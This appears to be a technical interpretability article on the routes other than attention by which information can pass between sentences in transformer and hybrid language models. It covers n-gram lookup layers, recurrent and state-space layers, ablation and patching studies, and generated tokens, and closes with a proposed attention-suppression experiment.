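In "Bob is hungry, but he", the three tokens before "he" are almost enough. The four-token sequence ending at "he" is "hungry, but he", so a stored row could directly encode that he probably won't eat. This works only because the clause is short. In "Bob was hungry after the meeting, but he", the sequence is "meeting, but he", which doesn't include the hunger. The table would also need a separate row for every wording, so it can store a few very common combinations but can't relate two sentences in general.

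The convolution reaches further back because it combines the gated results from positions $t$, $t-3$, $t-6$ and $t-9$, both in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and in the original Engram. Each result comes from sequences of up to three tokens, so together they cover the current token and the 11 before it, enough to cross the boundary between two short clauses. The original Engram model has two such layers, and the gates in the second depend on hidden states that the first has changed. Even with attention cut, a token 20 positions back could therefore have some influence, but only on how strongly the second layer weights the content it fetches. In practice the convolution may have little effect, since removing it from a smaller model barely increased the loss.

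The layer in *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) converts each hidden state into a set of short binary codes and uses the codes from the last two or three positions, instead of the tokens, to find a row in the table. In a model with 2 billion parameters, this scored an average of 0.62 points higher than Engram on five tests.

The codes can carry information from much further away than the lookup reaches. Suppose a head at "but" has already attended to "hungry". The code at "but" can then reflect both words, and so can the vector that the lookup fetches at "he". Attention carries the information over the long distance from "hungry" to "but". The attention pattern does not show the last step, from "but" to "he".

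### A state that carries the past

Recurrent and state-space layers can carry information across sentences without attention. An attention layer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, called the state, and updates it at every token.

The recurrent layers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are of a type called Gated DeltaNet. In each head, with $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ as row vectors, the state $S_t$ and the output $y_t$ are

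$$\tilde S_t = g_t\, S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \tilde S_t + \beta_t\, k_t^{\top}\big(v_t - k_t \tilde S_t\big), \qquad y_t = q_t S_t.$$

The layer first multiplies the old state by $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1, so that older content fades. It then looks up the value the state already holds for the current key, $k_t \tilde S_t$, and moves it a fraction $\beta_t$ of the way towards the new value. A repeated key therefore updates its old entry instead of adding a second one. Finally, the layer uses the query to read from the state. It computes $g_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the hidden state, so they vary with the text.

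Suppose each value is a single number and each key has two components. At "hungry", the state is empty, the key is (1, 0), the value is 4, and $\beta$ is 0.5, so the state becomes (2, 0). Suppose also that the comma, "but" and "he" all have the key (0, 1) and the value 0, and that $g$ is 0.9 at each of them. The first entry of the state then shrinks to $2 \times 0.9^3 \approx 1.46$. If the query at "he" is (1, 0), the layer outputs 1.46. The layer has therefore carried information from "hungry" to "he" without computing an attention weight between them.

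There is no fixed limit on how far the state can carry information. An entry loses half its strength after 69 tokens if $g$ is always 0.99, and after 693 tokens if $g$ is always 0.999. A head can also keep $g$ very close to 1 until the old content is no longer needed. Capacity is the tighter limit, because a state with $d_k$ rows can keep at most $d_k$ keys completely separate. Qwen Team gives this limit as the reason for keeping attention in every fourth layer, since no fixed-size state can reproduce exact retrieval of individual tokens.

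Gated DeltaNet layers also contain short convolutions, which mix each query, key and value with those of the few preceding tokens. Unlike an Engram address, the convolutions' inputs depend on hidden states, so their reach adds up across layers. If each convolution covers four tokens, one layer reaches three tokens back, and the 24 recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B together reach 72. That would often be enough to cross a sentence boundary, even without the recurrent state.

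### Weights for a state-space layer

It is possible to calculate something like an attention pattern for some of these layers. Xu and colleagues give the formula for Mamba-2, a common type of state-space layer. Leaving out a term for the current token, the output of a head at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} K_{ts}\, x_s, \qquad K_{ts} = (C_t \cdot B_s)\, \exp\!\Big(A \sum_{r=s+1}^{t} \Delta_r\Big)\, \Delta_s.$$

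Here $x_s$ is the head's input at position $s$, $B_s$ plays a role similar to a key, and $C_t$ plays one similar to a query. $A$ is a negative number, and $\Delta_r$ is a step size computed at each token. The weights $K_{ts}$ can be negative and need not sum to 1.

These weights also miss one kind of influence. A token with a large step size shrinks the contributions of all earlier tokens, whether or not later tokens read anything from it. For example, if $|A|\Delta$ is 2.3 at a paragraph break, the break reduces all earlier contributions to a tenth. Xu and colleagues proved that this influence doesn't depend on the weight that later positions give the token. In softmax attention, by contrast, the weight limits every effect of a small change to the token.

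### Whether retrieval in hybrid models still needs attention

Recurrent layers could carry information between sentences, but trained hybrid models seem to rely largely on their attention layers for exact retrieval. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma. Each prompt hid one fact in irrelevant text of up to 4,096 tokens. When they zeroed every attention head while the models generated their answers, retrieval fell to 0% in all three. Giving the models the text and question twice, a method meant to help recurrent layers retrieve, didn't restore it.

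They report that the roughly 15% of heads with the most concentrated attention were enough for near-perfect retrieval. The exact threshold is unclear because, for Jamba, they report the collapse at six of 32 heads per layer in one place and at four in another.

Other abilities depended less on attention. Without it, Jamba lost about 42 points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of language tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. So the recurrent layers may carry enough information for some comparisons between sentences. But the GLUE score is weak evidence for this because it averages nine tasks. Some of them involve only one sentence, and a model may be close to guessing on others even with attention.

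Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each kind of layer from two small hybrids and measured perplexity (lower is better):

| Model | Intact | Without recurrent or state-space parts | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

The figures for Qwen exaggerate the difference, because removing its recurrent parts meant skipping 18 whole layers, MLPs included, while removing attention meant skipping six. The first layer, which is recurrent, also matters far more than most. When Borobia and colleagues removed six layers at random, perplexity was 204,370 in a trial that removed the first layer and averaged 350 in the trials that kept it.

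Falcon allows a fairer comparison because each of its blocks runs attention and a state-space part side by side, so Borobia and colleagues could zero either one and keep the MLPs. Removing attention about tripled perplexity, while removing the state-space parts increased it 53-fold.

They also tested the models on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible of four endings to a short passage. Falcon's accuracy was 51% intact, 37% without attention and 27% without its state-space parts. Guessing would give 25%. The result without attention is some evidence that the state-space route can link a passage to its ending. But some wrong endings may be implausible on their own, so a model could beat 25% without using the passage. Scoring the endings without the passage would show how much of the 37% this explains.

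### Recurrent layers can set the query

Even when attention retrieves the information, recurrent layers can determine what it retrieves. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and a question about one of them. They started the model's answer with "The value of mango is", so the correct next word was "wood".

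In Qwen3.5-9B, the attention layer numbered 19 did most of the lookup, and the three recurrent layers just before it supplied the information about which pair to look up. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the output of those three layers at the last position from one run into the other. The model then answered the question from the other prompt in 99% of cases. Copying only the recurrent state from just before the last token worked equally often.

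Copying the input to these layers at the last position had no effect, so attention in earlier layers had not already delivered the name of the fruit to that position in a form the model could use. The recurrent state brought it there. This is direct evidence that a word in a hybrid model can reach a later prediction partly by a route that doesn't appear in the attention weights. The attention pattern of layer 19 shows the last token attending to "mango=wood", but not how that token received the information that the question was about mangoes.

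However, the prefilled answer repeats "mango" only a few tokens before the end, so this experiment doesn't establish that the state would carry the same information across a sentence. A version that ended with "The value is" would require that information to come from the question.

The three layers mainly affected the query. The right pair received the most attention on only about half of the prompts when Zeng and colleagues computed the query without these layers, but on every prompt when they computed the keys without them. Removing the three layers altogether still left the final answers correct, because later attention layers compensated. In the 0.8-billion-parameter version of the model, removing the corresponding layers reduced accuracy to 13%.

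Zeng and colleagues found that removing the first three recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B reduced accuracy to 1%, but replacing them with a linear map applied to each token separately restored it to 100%. These layers therefore don't need to move information between positions for this task, so the drop in accuracy isn't strong evidence for a recurrent route. Borobia and colleagues' perplexity figures may partly reflect the same loss of per-token processing, since their ablation also removed the early layers.

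### Experts and compressed attention

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two other features that do not bypass attention, though they might appear to. The model chooses experts for each token using scores, plus corrections that balance the load across experts. Training adjusts these corrections only after each step, so they do not make tokens in the same text compete for experts.

The model also merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry before its heads attend to distant text. Information from those tokens still needs attention to reach a later position, but the attention weight shows only that a head read from the group, not which token in it mattered.

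The merged entries also make the depth limit stricter. In layers 21 to 40, the entries for distant text come from hidden states after layer 20. If the model computes something in layer 25 at an early token, a distant later token can't read it directly. The result would have to pass through a series of short attention windows, or the model would have to write it in its output.

### Text the model has written

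Each token a model writes is fed back in at the first layer, so generation allows more sequential steps of computation than the layers provide in a single forward pass. The token can also carry a discourse relation forward. If a model writes "However" after two conflicting sentences, it can continue with a contrast without attending to those sentences again.

Each token can carry only a little information. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 129,280 tokens in its vocabulary, so choosing one conveys at most 17 bits, while a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers. A predictable token conveys far less, about 0.15 bits if its probability was 0.9. A model can overcome this limit by writing more tokens, as reasoning models do when they write out intermediate steps.

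This route also depends on attention at most stages. If it were the only link between positions, each new token would depend only on the one before it, and only the last token of the prompt could affect the output. In normal use, attention carries information from earlier sentences to the position where the model writes "However", and later tokens attend to that word.

The route disappears when researchers analyse a finished text in one pass, because the tokens are then fixed. Sightline does this with a model's own output. For each head, Xu and colleagues record the average and maximum attention from output positions to a placeholder. Using the maximum means that one strong read counts even if the rest of the output mostly builds on words the model has already written.

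### Which routes can link sentences

The table gives the reach of each route with attention between positions cut:

| Route | Reach | Can it link sentences? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-token table without convolution (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 3 tokens | No, apart from very short clauses in common wording |
| Three-token table with convolution (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) | 11 tokens | Only near the boundary between them |
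| Convolutions inside recurrent layers, if each covers four tokens | 3 tokens per layer, 72 in 24 layers | Yes, if they are close together |
| Recurrent or state-space layer | No fixed limit | Yes |
| Tokens the model writes | 1 token per step | Only while it is generating text |

In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, information can move between positions within a local phrase without attention, but most discourse relations still require it. A relation between two full sentences needs attention, although the connective next to the predicted word may not. In a hybrid model, discourse information can also bypass attention, because a recurrent state can carry information about one sentence into the next.

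It is still unknown how much of a discourse relation travels this way, because the studies of hybrids tested retrieval, general benchmarks and perplexity. Attention suppression could answer this question. A researcher could take pairs of texts whose first sentences differ but have the same length, such as "Bob is hungry." and "Bob is full.", followed by the same second sentence, and then block attention from the whole second sentence to the first in every attention layer.

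In a standard transformer, the predictions within the second sentence would then be identical for both texts. In a hybrid, any remaining difference would have come through the other routes. To measure the recurrent contribution another way, the researcher could leave attention intact and swap the two runs' recurrent states at the sentence boundary. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the researcher would also have to switch off the n-gram layer, which gives the first 11 tokens of the second sentence access to tokens in the first.
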